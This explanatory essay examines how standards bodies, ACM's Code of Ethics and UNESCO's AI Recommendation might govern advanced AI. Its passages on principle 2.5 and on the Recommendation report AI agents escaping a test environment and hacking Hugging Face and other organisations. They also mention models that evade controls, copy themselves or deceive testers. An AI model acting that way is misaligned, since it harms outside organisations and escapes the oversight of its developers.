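# How technical standards bodies such as ACM, IEEE and UNESCO might shape the governance of advanced AI

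## What is a technical standard, and which bodies write them for AI?

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to make, test or manage something, so that many people can do it the same way. Standards fix the gauge of railway track and the dimensions of shipping containers. Over the past decade, standards organisations have begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI), on subjects such as risk management, data quality and bias. Professional societies and United Nations agencies have also published codes and recommendations. Discussions of AI governance often group these documents together, along with the bodies that publish them, such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO).

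Of ACM, IEEE and UNESCO, only IEEE writes technical standards in the strict sense. ACM has a code of ethics for people who work in computing, and UNESCO has a recommendation addressed to governments. None of the three can pass a law or fine a company, so the effect of their documents depends on whether legislators, customers or employers adopt them.

### Standards, laws, codes and company policies

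In the strict sense, a standard is a document that its drafters have agreed by consensus and a recognised body has approved. It sets out rules, guidance or features for an activity or its results, which people can apply again and again, and it aims at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". This definition comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. Roberts and Ziosi adopt it in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study that draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. Some scholars use the word more loosely, for any influential rule from an expert group. Roberts and Ziosi reject that usage because it covers too many kinds of document to analyse together.

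A law is compulsory, unlike a standard. An early edition of the guide (ISO, 1976) defined a regulation as a binding document adopted by an authority with the legal power to do so. ISO has no such power. A company that ignores ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, does nothing unlawful unless a statute or contract requires it to comply.

Codes of ethics describe the conduct a profession or group expects of its members, usually in general terms that leave much to individual judgement. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) counts codes of conduct as a separate kind of "soft law" (guidance without legal force) that people sometimes confuse with standards.

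A company's own policy differs from a standard because it involves neither consensus nor a recognised body. The important examples in AI are safety frameworks, in which developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) link dangerous capabilities of their models to the safeguards they promise to apply. Each developer writes its own framework and can change it without anyone else's agreement.

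HZN, the Croatian standards body, publishes the Guide 2 definition with a note that standards should be based on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". This condition is hard to meet for frontier AI, because experience with each new model is short. It is even harder to meet for transformative AI, which would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by doing most of the work that people are now paid for, because nobody has experience of running such a system.

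### The bodies

ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency that also writes standards. Its members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). These three are the formal international bodies, and the World Trade Organization recognises them all. ITU distinguishes IEEE slightly from them by calling it "practitioner-driven", since IEEE's members are individual engineers and other professionals, but its standards arm also has formal procedures for drafting and approval.

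| Body | What it is | Who belongs to it | One of its AI documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | International standards bodies | One national standards body per country in each | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation |
| ITU | UN agency and standards body | States, with companies, universities and others | ITU-T Y.3176, on AI in telecommunications networks |
| CEN and CENELEC | European standards bodies | National standards bodies of European countries | Standards to support the EU's AI Act |
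| IEEE | Professional society with a standards arm | Individual engineers and other professionals | IEEE 7003-2024, on bias in algorithms |
| ACM | Professional society | Individual computing professionals, researchers and students | Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (2018) |
| UNESCO | UN agency | States | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) |

ACM and UNESCO still belong in this discussion because engineering committees handle questions of value badly, and somebody has to address those questions. Roberts and Ziosi point out that the ISO and IEC technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. One of their interviewees gave the example of the four-fifths rule in the United States, which flags possible discrimination when the selection rate for a protected group falls below 80%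 of the rate for the most favoured group. The interviewee said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. Better measurement cannot settle such a disagreement. States can negotiate a common principle at UNESCO, and the International Chamber of Commerce names UNESCO among the intergovernmental bodies whose principles and terminology feed into later technical standards.

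### How ISO and IEC produce a standard

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 1/SC 42, whose best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001. A new single rulebook for both organisations entered into force on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) announced in May. ISO/IEC (2026) gives the ballot lengths and thresholds that now apply to the stages of developing a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 went through earlier versions of these stages.

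Countries cast the votes, one each. A country may join the committee as a participating member, which must vote on every formal question, or as an observer, which can comment and attend meetings. SC 42 had 48 participating members in ITU's 2025 count.

Work begins with a proposal, often from a national standards body. The participating members have 12 weeks to vote on it, which the committee's chair can shorten to eight. The proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting are in favour and enough of the supporters commit experts to the work: at least five countries, or four in a committee of 16 or fewer. Abstentions do not count, and neither does a "no" without a stated reason. (An older ISO guide to voting, still in circulation, gives a simple majority for this step.)

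A working group then writes the draft. Countries nominate its members, but formally the members act in a personal capacity, not on national instructions. The committee's Working Group 1, with ANSI as secretariat, drafted ISO/IEC 42001.

When the working group is satisfied, the draft goes to the full committee, whose members have at least eight weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and it may go through several drafts before the chair judges that consensus exists. Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", after an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments. Objectors have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto, and the committee's leadership decides whether their opposition is serious enough to prevent consensus.

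The enquiry stage opens the draft to every national body in ISO and IEC, including those outside the committee, for a 12-week vote. The draft has to meet two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions again don't count, and neither do votes against that lack technical comments. The quarter rule can be the stricter of the two. If all 48 participating members of SC 42 vote and nobody else does, the two-thirds rule allows 16 votes against, while the quarter rule allows only 12. To pass with 16 opponents inside the committee, a draft would need votes in favour from at least 16 countries outside it.

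Drafts sometimes fail a vote, as ISO/IEC 29500, a file format for office documents, did in its first vote in September 2007. After a meeting on the objections, countries had 30 days to change their votes, and the draft then passed with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against, Quality Digest reported.

If the enquiry vote leads to technical changes, a final draft normally goes back to all national bodies for a six-week vote under the same two conditions, with no further technical changes allowed. Otherwise, the text can go straight to publication. The final draft of 42001, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is dated 22 September 2023 and includes a warning that nobody may yet refer to it as an International Standard. IEC (2023) lists the finished 51-page document as published on 18 December 2023.

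At their default lengths, the three ballots and the comment period take 38 weeks in total, not counting the time needed to draft the text and answer comments. Roberts and Ziosi give 18, 24 or 36 months as the time an ISO standard takes. The new rulebook replaces these separate timetables with a single limit of 36 months to reach the final vote. A project can get one extension of up to 12 months, and if it still hasn't reached the vote by then, the organisations cancel it automatically. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) dates the start of work on 42001 to 26 August 2020, almost 40 months before publication. The final draft appeared about four weeks after the 36-month mark, so under the new rules the project would have needed the extension if its 36 months had started on that date.

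National bodies may republish the finished text as their own standard. Slovenia did so with 42001 in May 2026, in a version that is also a European standard, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026). Such adoption does not make a text a harmonised standard, meaning one the European Commission has requested to support an EU law.

Companies have no vote at any stage, but they employ many of the experts. Some interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies place staff on the national committees of several countries and so influence more than one vote. Another interviewee said that well-paid industry specialists spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Outsiders can hardly check these accounts, because the standards bodies release very little about who proposed or drafted a given text.

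### What a standard can require, and who checks

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, a type of process standard that covers how a whole organisation sets policy, assigns duties, manages risk and corrects faults. Like other process standards, it prescribes steps for an organisation to carry out but does not specify what result the product must reach. A company must show, for example, that it has a way to evaluate and reduce the risks of its AI systems. A standard for shipping containers, by contrast, gives dimensions and performance requirements that an inspector can measure on the container itself.

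Exact requirements and tests for AI tend to appear in technical specifications, which are more detailed than standards and often quicker to write. An ISO or IEC committee can publish one when a subject is still developing or when full agreement on a standard has proved impossible. This takes the votes of two-thirds of the committee's participating members in an eight-week ballot, but not a vote of all national bodies. ISO/IEC TS 12791, on the treatment of unwanted bias, is an example. Roberts and Ziosi also apply the term to documents from outside the formal bodies, such as the safety benchmarks of MLCommons, an engineering consortium. They think a standard for advanced AI, unlike one for containers, cannot stand alone, because it may require a company to evaluate its model but somebody else has to supply the evaluation.

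Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. A company can do this itself. In certification, an outside body does the check and confirms the result in writing. An audit firm can certify, for instance, that a developer's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation is a check on the certifying firms. In Britain, for instance, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service assesses whether they are competent to issue certificates.

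### Why companies adopt some standards unprompted

Wi-Fi follows a family of IEEE standards called IEEE 802.11, and no government has to force manufacturers to use them. A laptop with a different wireless system could not connect to other companies' routers, so few people would buy it. Connection standards like these are self-enforcing, because a company that departs from them bears the loss. Some link organisations instead of machines, as standard licence terms do when developers share models and datasets.

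Pollution is the usual example of the opposite case. A factory pays for a filter and its neighbours get the clean air, so a filter standard does not spread just because it is good. Most AI standards on safety and ethics are harm-limiting standards of this sort. A developer that delays a release to test for bias bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who never bought its product, and a competitor that skips the tests can release sooner. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that such standards typically need an outside incentive from regulation, reputation or commerce. They also find comparatively little demand for connection standards in advanced AI, since one company's model seldom has to work with another's.

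The division is not exact, because many AI standards also aim to reconcile the rules of different countries. Companies have their own motive to support that aim, since following one set of procedures in every market is cheaper than following a dozen. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, argues for international standards largely for this reason. But a weak standard would serve this purpose as well as a strict one, provided it applied everywhere.

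Attendance at the committees fits the theory. Internet companies took part in standard-setting because their networks could not function without common protocols. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal bodies because they had no tradition of taking part and their models run without an ISO standard. Those developers put their effort into newer, faster groups, which write documents that resemble standards but do not go through a vote of national bodies.

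## Does ACM's code of ethics change what computing professionals do?

A code of ethics addresses the people who build AI, so it could influence a frontier developer even if the company's managers never attend a standards committee. ACM's Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct guides computing professionals who believe a system is dangerous. But there is little evidence that the code changes their decisions, and the penalties for breaking it matter little to an engineer in industry.

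### What the Code requires

ACM's governing Council adopted the current Code on 22 June 2018, replacing a version from 1992. ACM (2018) intends it to guide everyone who works in computing, including students and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way". Only ACM members have to commit to it. The Code places no duties on companies themselves, although some of its principles concern their leaders.

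The ACM Code has 25 principles in four groups. Seven are general, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. Nine cover professional work, including competence and the evaluation of risk, and seven apply especially to leaders, meaning anyone with influence or managerial responsibility. The last two deal with compliance. Readers have to weigh the principles together, and according to the preamble, the Code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

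The drafters had machine learning in mind. In Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, they described growing concern about algorithms that emerge from machine learning instead of coming directly from a designer. Principle 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and mitigating the risks of such systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, it needs "frequent reassessment of risk" as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". The code therefore permits the release of an unpredictable system if somebody keeps reassessing its risks. Professionals must also report to "appropriate parties" any issue that might result in major risk.

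Several other principles bear on advanced AI:

- Under 1.2, professionals must report signs of risk. If leaders fail to act, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", after a careful assessment, because misguided reports can do harm too.
- Under 1.7, they may break confidentiality when the information is evidence of a violation of the law or the Code, but only to tell appropriate authorities.
- Under 2.9, when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option "may be to not implement the system".
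- Under 3.7, leaders must monitor systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Where no appropriate standards of care exist, professionals have a duty to make sure that somebody develops them.

### Applying principle 2.5 to a frontier model

Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model that can run programs and use websites with little supervision. Its tests have found no unacceptable danger, but the testers cannot foresee everything the model will do once millions of people use it. Such doubt is reasonable, because in July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

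Principle 2.5 clearly rules out releasing this model based on a single round of tests. It probably also counts against publishing the model's weights, the numerical values needed to run a copy. After publication, the developer could still test its own copy, but it could not see how other people used theirs or recall those copies. A lenient reader might answer that outside researchers can reassess the model, since the clause leaves open who must do it.

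The clause also does not specify how often "frequent" is, how much risk is too much, or what finding should lead the developer to withdraw the model. A developer could evaluate its model every month, record a growing danger and still satisfy the wording on reassessment. Principle 1.2 adds a duty to mitigate unintended harm "as much as possible". The Code sets no thresholds, though developers try to set them in their own safety frameworks.

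The Code also does not define deployment. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, when the condition on deployment may not yet have applied. The duties to take extraordinary care and to report major risks would still have applied.

An engineer who thinks the release is wrong can object, report the risk or decline the work. Under principle 2.6 of the Code, a professional's own ethical judgement should be "the final guide" in deciding whether to accept an assignment. But the engineer can't stop the release. Executives can, and they should treat the public good as their central concern, but they may sincerely believe that an early release serves it. So two ACM members could apply the Code in good faith and reach opposite decisions.

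### ACM's statements on AI policy

ACM's policy statements are more specific than the Code, and they address legislators as well as professionals. ACM's *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) sets out nine principles, ranging from the competence of designers to carbon emissions. Under these principles, developers should carry out extensive impact assessments before deployment and make it easier for third parties to test their systems, for example by dropping terms of service that discourage researchers from publishing results. Independent verification should be mandatory for systems with a critical impact on life and well-being. An organisation that detects a problem should document the circumstances in which it would suspend or end the system's use. This is close to the withdrawal rule missing from principle 2.5 of the Code, except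 that the organisation chooses the circumstances itself.

The 2022 statement also concedes that principles are not enough. Baeza-Yates and Matthews write that market forces can hardly be expected to make companies balance risks to society against their own interests, so public policy has to require, or at least encourage, impact assessments. They call the nine principles "inspirational" and leave liability to the law.

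ACM followed in June 2023 with principles for generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images, code and other content. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023), a summary by the society's special interest group on AI, lists four new subjects: ownership, limits on use, control of personal data and correction of errors. The principles warned of "significant or even catastrophic harm" and said existing ways of avoiding it would probably not be enough. BigDATAwire (2023) reported that they recommended new laws to limit the use of generative AI in certain situations.

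In an October 2025 policy brief, ACM's Europe Technology Policy Committee defined agents as systems that can set or refine plans and carry out tasks "with minimal or no human oversight", and discussed how such systems could escape human control. ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025) gives the brief's main recommendations, which are that oversight should continue while a system operates and that the EU should amend its AI Act to require this. Under Principle 2.5 of ACM's 2018 code, professionals were already expected to keep reassessing a system in use.

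ACM cannot discipline anyone merely for ignoring these statements. Communications of the ACM lists three sets of policies that can lead to sanctions: the rules on publications, the policy against harassment and the Code. A member who skips an impact assessment risks a sanction only if the omission also violates the Code.

### What happens to a member who breaks the Code

Complaints go to ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics, which is also responsible for publicising and interpreting the Code. Under the procedures in place in 2022, a complaint must concern a member of ACM or of one of its special interest groups, and should normally arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation.

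The committee's chair decides whether to pursue a complaint. If so, ACM staff or committee members can interview the people involved and review documents. The chair then decides, in consultation with ACM's chief executive, whether the member broke the Code. Possible sanctions include a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or from publishing with ACM, suspension and expulsion. If the full Council hears the case, three-quarters of all Council members must vote for a sanction to impose it. Members can appeal within 30 days. Appeals now go to an Appeals Committee, and ACM expects members to present new material or other substantive information.

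The chair and the chief executive may decline any complaint, such as one about a dispute in which another organisation has a greater interest, or about conduct already subject to legal action or a government investigation. A dangerous release by a frontier developer could easily fit both descriptions. ACM also keeps proceedings confidential as far as it reasonably can, although it may announce the outcome to members, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it has punished anyone for unsafe technical work.

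A publishing ban could damage an academic career, but expulsion from ACM would have little effect on most engineers at an AI company. They need no licence to train or release a model, so they could go on doing the same job, whereas a doctor or lawyer who loses their licence cannot lawfully practise in that jurisdiction. Licensing also makes it harder to replace a professional who refuses to do something. A hospital cannot replace an unwilling surgeon with an unlicensed one, but an AI company can give the task to any other capable employee.

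### An experiment on the Code

Even without effective penalties, the Code might change decisions by reminding people of their duties. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this in the United States on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

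Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers chose about half of them at random (29 students and 49 professionals) and told them that the ACM Code was the backbone of the company's culture. This group saw a short version of the Code with a link to the full text. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read only that the company had strong ethical standards. In each of 11 short scenarios, everyone then chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Many of the scenarios came from dilemmas that developers had described on an online forum.

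The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any scenario, among either students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 43% of those with the Code and 38% of those without it said they would write such software, a gap that chance could easily produce. The researchers repeated the analysis without the students who had barely looked at the background material, and again found no effect. In a release from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill said it was admirable for ACM to keep its code up to date. But since the code had shown no effect on developers' decisions, Murphy-Hill said, the question was what the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

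The result does not rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a shift of ten percentage points. Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. When the choice was between staying late at work and copying company data to a personal drive, 27 of 29 students with the Code and 32 of 34 without it chose to stay late. The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what people said they would do, and that a real dilemma offers more than two options.

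Research on other codes of ethics has produced mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite a study of information systems employees in which codes did little to prevent computer misuse.

### Teaching, shared language and refusal

A code may change behavior too slowly for an experiment of this kind to detect. It can give teachers a syllabus and colleagues a common vocabulary, and an employee who refuses unethical work can cite it, which carries more weight than a personal objection. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, Don Gotterbarn, who led the drafting of the 2018 Code, described a long-term aim of getting programmers and company leaders to routinely consider technology's effects on society.

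The drafters offer some support from experience, writing in Communications of the ACM that people used the 1992 Code to teach students, guide decisions at work and help with legal issues. They add that the ethics committee often receives questions about applying the Code, many in recent years about AI and robotics. These accounts come from people who promote the Code, and they cannot show how many professionals act on the Code.

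The survey answers in the experiment suggest that the code has limited reach. Only 24 of the 63 students and 39 of the 105 professionals knew before the study that ACM had a code of ethics. Some of the others may have learned similar principles under another name, but the code itself can hardly have been a shared language for the participants, since most of them had not heard of it.

There is a little more evidence for teaching through cases. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story behind one of the scenarios, and none of them said they would write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the story were significantly more willing to write the software. The researchers had not assigned this knowledge at random, so the students who followed the news may already have cared more about ethics. Still, the result somewhat supports ACM's practice of publishing case studies alongside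 the Code.

The Volkswagen case gives little reason to expect engineers to refuse unethical work. McNamara and colleagues note that software engineers there raised objections with management but did not take their concerns to the authorities. Staff at AI companies have recently gone further in public. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement does not mention the ACM Code. The signatories argued that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and an engineer who refuses an assignment because of the Code does not remove that pressure.

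## What does UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics oblige states to do?

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence obliges member states only to submit it to their own authorities and report to UNESCO on what they have done about it. Its provisions on AI itself, including those on surveillance and human control, are voluntary.

### Two duties of procedure

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. About 300 people, including representatives of 102 member states, had met that April and June to negotiate the draft, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). The 193 member states approved the result unanimously, according to the UN Development Programme's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025).

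UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) gives member states two duties whenever the General Conference adopts a recommendation or a convention. Each state must submit the text to its "competent authorities", such as a parliament or ministry, within a year of the end of the session, which for the AI Recommendation meant by 24 November 2022. States must also report on the action they have taken, at times that the General Conference decides. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and binds only the states that go on to approve it. A recommendation needs a simple majority and never becomes binding in this way.

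A state could meet both duties by sending the text to a ministry and reporting that the ministry had decided to do nothing. Under UNESCO's Constitution, states that fall far behind on their financial contributions normally lose their vote, but there is no penalty for skipping the submission or the report. UNESCO is also barred from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

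In the opening clauses of its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), UNESCO asks states to apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other measures. Some descriptions make the Recommendation sound stronger, such as ITU's 2025 statement that it "commits all 194 Member States" to principles like transparency and human oversight. A database entry from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is closer to the text and describes implementation as voluntary.

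### The firmest provisions

The Recommendation has 141 paragraphs. It sets out four values (human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies) and ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Most of the remaining paragraphs cover 11 policy areas, such as data, health, gender and the labour market.

The clearest limits concern what governments may do with AI and who answers for it:

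- On surveillance, "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes".
- On responsibility, "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability".
- On lethal or life-saving choices, "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems".
- On legal status, "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves".

Legal personality allows a company to own property, sign contracts and be sued. If an AI system had it, a developer might try to shift liability onto the system. A state that followed the Recommendation would rule out this defence by not granting AI systems legal personality.

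The sentence on surveillance is weaker than it looks because it doesn't define social scoring (usually, rating people on their behaviour to decide how to treat them) or mass surveillance. A government with a large surveillance programme could therefore vote for it and claim that its own programme was targeted.

Other provisions get less attention but matter more for the companies that build AI. Developers should broadly test systems that may threaten human rights before releasing them. States should protect whistle-blowers and consider certifying AI systems. A developer from a country with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when exporting to countries that have none. States and international organisations should develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", which the Recommendation does not itself set, so that assessors can determine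 how far a system complies.

### Highly capable and autonomous systems

The Recommendation avoids a fixed definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. It describes AI systems broadly, as systems that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour and operate with "varying degrees of autonomy". A frontier model from 2026 falls well within this description, although the text is almost five years old.

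The Recommendation also covers a system's whole life cycle, beginning with research and development, so it applies to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face more clearly than ACM's condition on deployment does. Under the Recommendation, a state should make sure it can attribute responsibility for such an event to a person or an existing legal entity, here presumably OpenAI, and should investigate and redress the harm.

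The Recommendation contains much less on preventing such an event. It states that humans should make the final determination when a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse. People may cede control to AI "in limited contexts", but the choice to do so remains theirs. These provisions assume that a person delegates a task knowingly and can take it back. The passages on safety and governance set no capability threshold above which a developer must add safeguards or stop, and they do not address models that evade their operators' controls, copy themselves or deceive the people testing them. The text's long-term concern is mainly that AI could challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency".

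### How the two tools work

UNESCO has developed two main tools for applying the Recommendation. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) examines a country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment examines a single AI system or project. A network of specialists, AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, helps governments use both, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024).

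Governments choose whether to have a readiness assessment. The assessors collect information under five headings: law and regulation, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technology and infrastructure. They then describe where the country stands and recommend policies. In Angola, the work took six months and relied on a questionnaire. allAfrica's *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (2026) reports that the country was prepared on 50.9% of the indicators, partially prepared on 32.7% and unprepared on 16%. The final report puts Angola's overall readiness at "more than 83%", evidently by adding the first two figures, which counts partial preparation as preparation.

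The Recommendation describes what an ethical impact assessment should include. Suppose a ministry wants software that flags suspected welfare fraud. Put in order, the provisions would work roughly like this:

1. Officials consider whether AI is appropriate for the task at all and, if so, which method to use. If the system would violate the state's human rights obligations, the state should prohibit its use.
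2. They identify the benefits and risks, especially for vulnerable people, and give citizens a chance to take part.
3. The developer tests the software before release, under real-world conditions if necessary.
4. Outside reviewers examine the system, and the ministry opens the assessment to the public where appropriate.
5. The ministry keeps monitoring the software while it is in use.

This procedure suits a system with one purpose and an identifiable group of people its mistakes might harm. A frontier model has neither, and nobody can decide whether AI is an appropriate method for the millions of tasks users may give it, so the first step must wait until somebody builds a particular product or service with the model. The developer could still test for dangerous capabilities beforehand, but the Recommendation does not specify which ones to test for.

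### India's assessment

India's readiness assessment is among the most thorough. UNESCO carried it out with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. Between November 2024 and June 2025, they consulted more than 600 experts, including officials, academics, technology companies and civil society groups. The project took nearly 15 months, according to a senior official quoted in Outlook Business' *Tier II and III Cities Lag in AI Awareness*. The report was released in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

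The first part of the report describes the state of AI in India and the second recommends what to do. Hindustan Times' *UNESCO report urges India to review AI risks, environmental impact* lists several of the recommendations. India's AI Safety Institute would map risks across sectors and develop a common classification of harms, perhaps with a public record of AI failures. A legal review would examine whether existing laws, including the data protection law, deal adequately with harm from AI. The environment ministry would study AI's energy and water use.

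The government's response was friendly and noncommittal. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, called the report a "report card" and said it would help inform India's work on AI, which he said was flexible enough for "mid-course corrections". He did not promise the risk study or the legal review in the remarks the two outlets quoted. The ministry had recently tightened its rules for social media companies, which now have to label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material within three hours. That change came before the report, so the published recommendations can't have prompted it. In India's case, the consultation, diagnosis and recommendations are well documented, but a new law or policy resulting from them is not.

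The government of Laos announced in January 2026 that the findings of its assessment would guide a forthcoming national AI strategy, according to Laotian Times' *Laos Develops National AI Strategy Guided by UNESCO Ethics Framework* (2026). iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that a member of Colombia's national commission for UNESCO told a meeting that the country had already built the Recommendation into national strategies and policies. This is the Colombian government's account of its own record, and it does not show which policies would have been different without the Recommendation.

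### How many countries, and what outsiders have found

The number of countries that use UNESCO's tools has grown quickly. ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10* gives the number as "over 50". In its 2025 report, ITU quoted UNESCO as saying it had worked with nearly 60 countries, mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. By early 2026, the Laotian Times was reporting 77 countries, about two-fifths of UNESCO's membership.

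These figures count countries that "use" the tools or "work with" UNESCO, which a country can do long before it publishes an assessment. The closest to a count of completed assessments comes from Tim Curtis, UNESCO's representative in New Delhi, who said that UNESCO had conducted the assessment in more than 70 countries, according to Hindustan Times. Even that figure would count written reports, which governments may not act on.

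There is little independent evidence on whether the readiness assessment reports lead to policy. The Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), a group of countries that fund international organisations, reviewed UNESCO as a whole. MOPAN (2025) concluded that UNESCO has the expertise and authority to influence governments across the world, and that it has become better at influencing policy. But it also found that UNESCO's monitoring needs more indicators of the changes that follow from its work. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2026) found that UNESCO does not yet use the results of its evaluations systematically in planning. These findings are not specific to AI, but a weakness in tracking outcomes would make it hard to tell whether the readiness assessments work.

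The assessments are a poor basis for comparing countries. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the RAM as a diagnostic process rather than a fixed set of criteria for comparing what national policies contain. An outside index could help. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) matches its indicators to the Recommendation's principles and policy areas, but has none for development and international cooperation. Even a good index would not show whether UNESCO's assessments led governments to regulate AI, because governments volunteer for them and those that do may already have been planning to regulate.

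### The United States' withdrawal

The United States wasn't a member of UNESCO when the General Conference adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in June 2023, seven months after the deadline for submitting the text to national authorities, and the Constitution sets no separate deadline for states that join later. On 22 July 2025 it gave notice that it would leave for a third time. Under the Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so the United States remains a full member until the end of 2026, as Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) confirms. The government said continued involvement was "not in the national interest", according to Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO*.

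The US withdrawal from UNESCO has little legal effect, because the United States could have ignored the Recommendation as a member, though it will no longer have to report on how it has applied the text. The political effect is larger, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, and the government with the most direct power over them will have no vote on any revision. Experts cited by Axios expect the withdrawal to increase China's influence in the UN system.

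UNESCO may also find it harder to pay for consultants and workshops in countries that need help with an assessment. MOPAN notes that UNESCO received significant additional funds only when the United States rejoined. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) reports that in October 2025 board members shared a sense of urgency about UNESCO's finances.

The Recommendation can still affect American companies, because member states can apply it to foreign companies that do business in their jurisdictions. India, for example, could require an impact assessment from any developer that wants to sell a system to an Indian ministry. But a small country that made the same demand would risk losing access to the product. A rule for sales to ministries also would not govern how a developer trains or tests its next model in California.

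### UNESCO's case for a voluntary text

UNESCO presents the Recommendation as voluntary by design. In a statement quoted in Global Issues' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021), it called the Recommendation the first global framework of its kind and said that it gave states "the responsibility to apply it at their level". A binding treaty would probably have attracted fewer states or contained weaker provisions. Because the text is voluntary, countries that disagree about politics and religion could endorse the same principles and adapt them later. At UNESCO's AI ethics forum in Riyadh in September 2026, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, the head of Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, defended this approach, arguing for common principles with policies that fit each country's priorities and culture (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*,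 2026).

The case is strongest for countries that have no AI law and few officials to write one. They had little say in earlier debates on AI ethics, as the Recommendation acknowledges, but at UNESCO each has a vote equal to China's. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) judges the principles likely to influence many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and notes that Latin American and Caribbean states expressly aligned themselves with them in the Santiago Declaration. A readiness assessment also gives a ministry a list of gaps in the country's laws and a reason to consult people outside government.

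ITU observes that implementation is at an early stage and that concepts such as fairness and accountability remain open to interpretation. Because states can also adapt the Recommendation, two governments can both claim to follow it while demanding different things of the same developer, or nothing at all. At the Riyadh forum, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, conceded that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI and said the forum's task was to explore how to turn the principles into practice.

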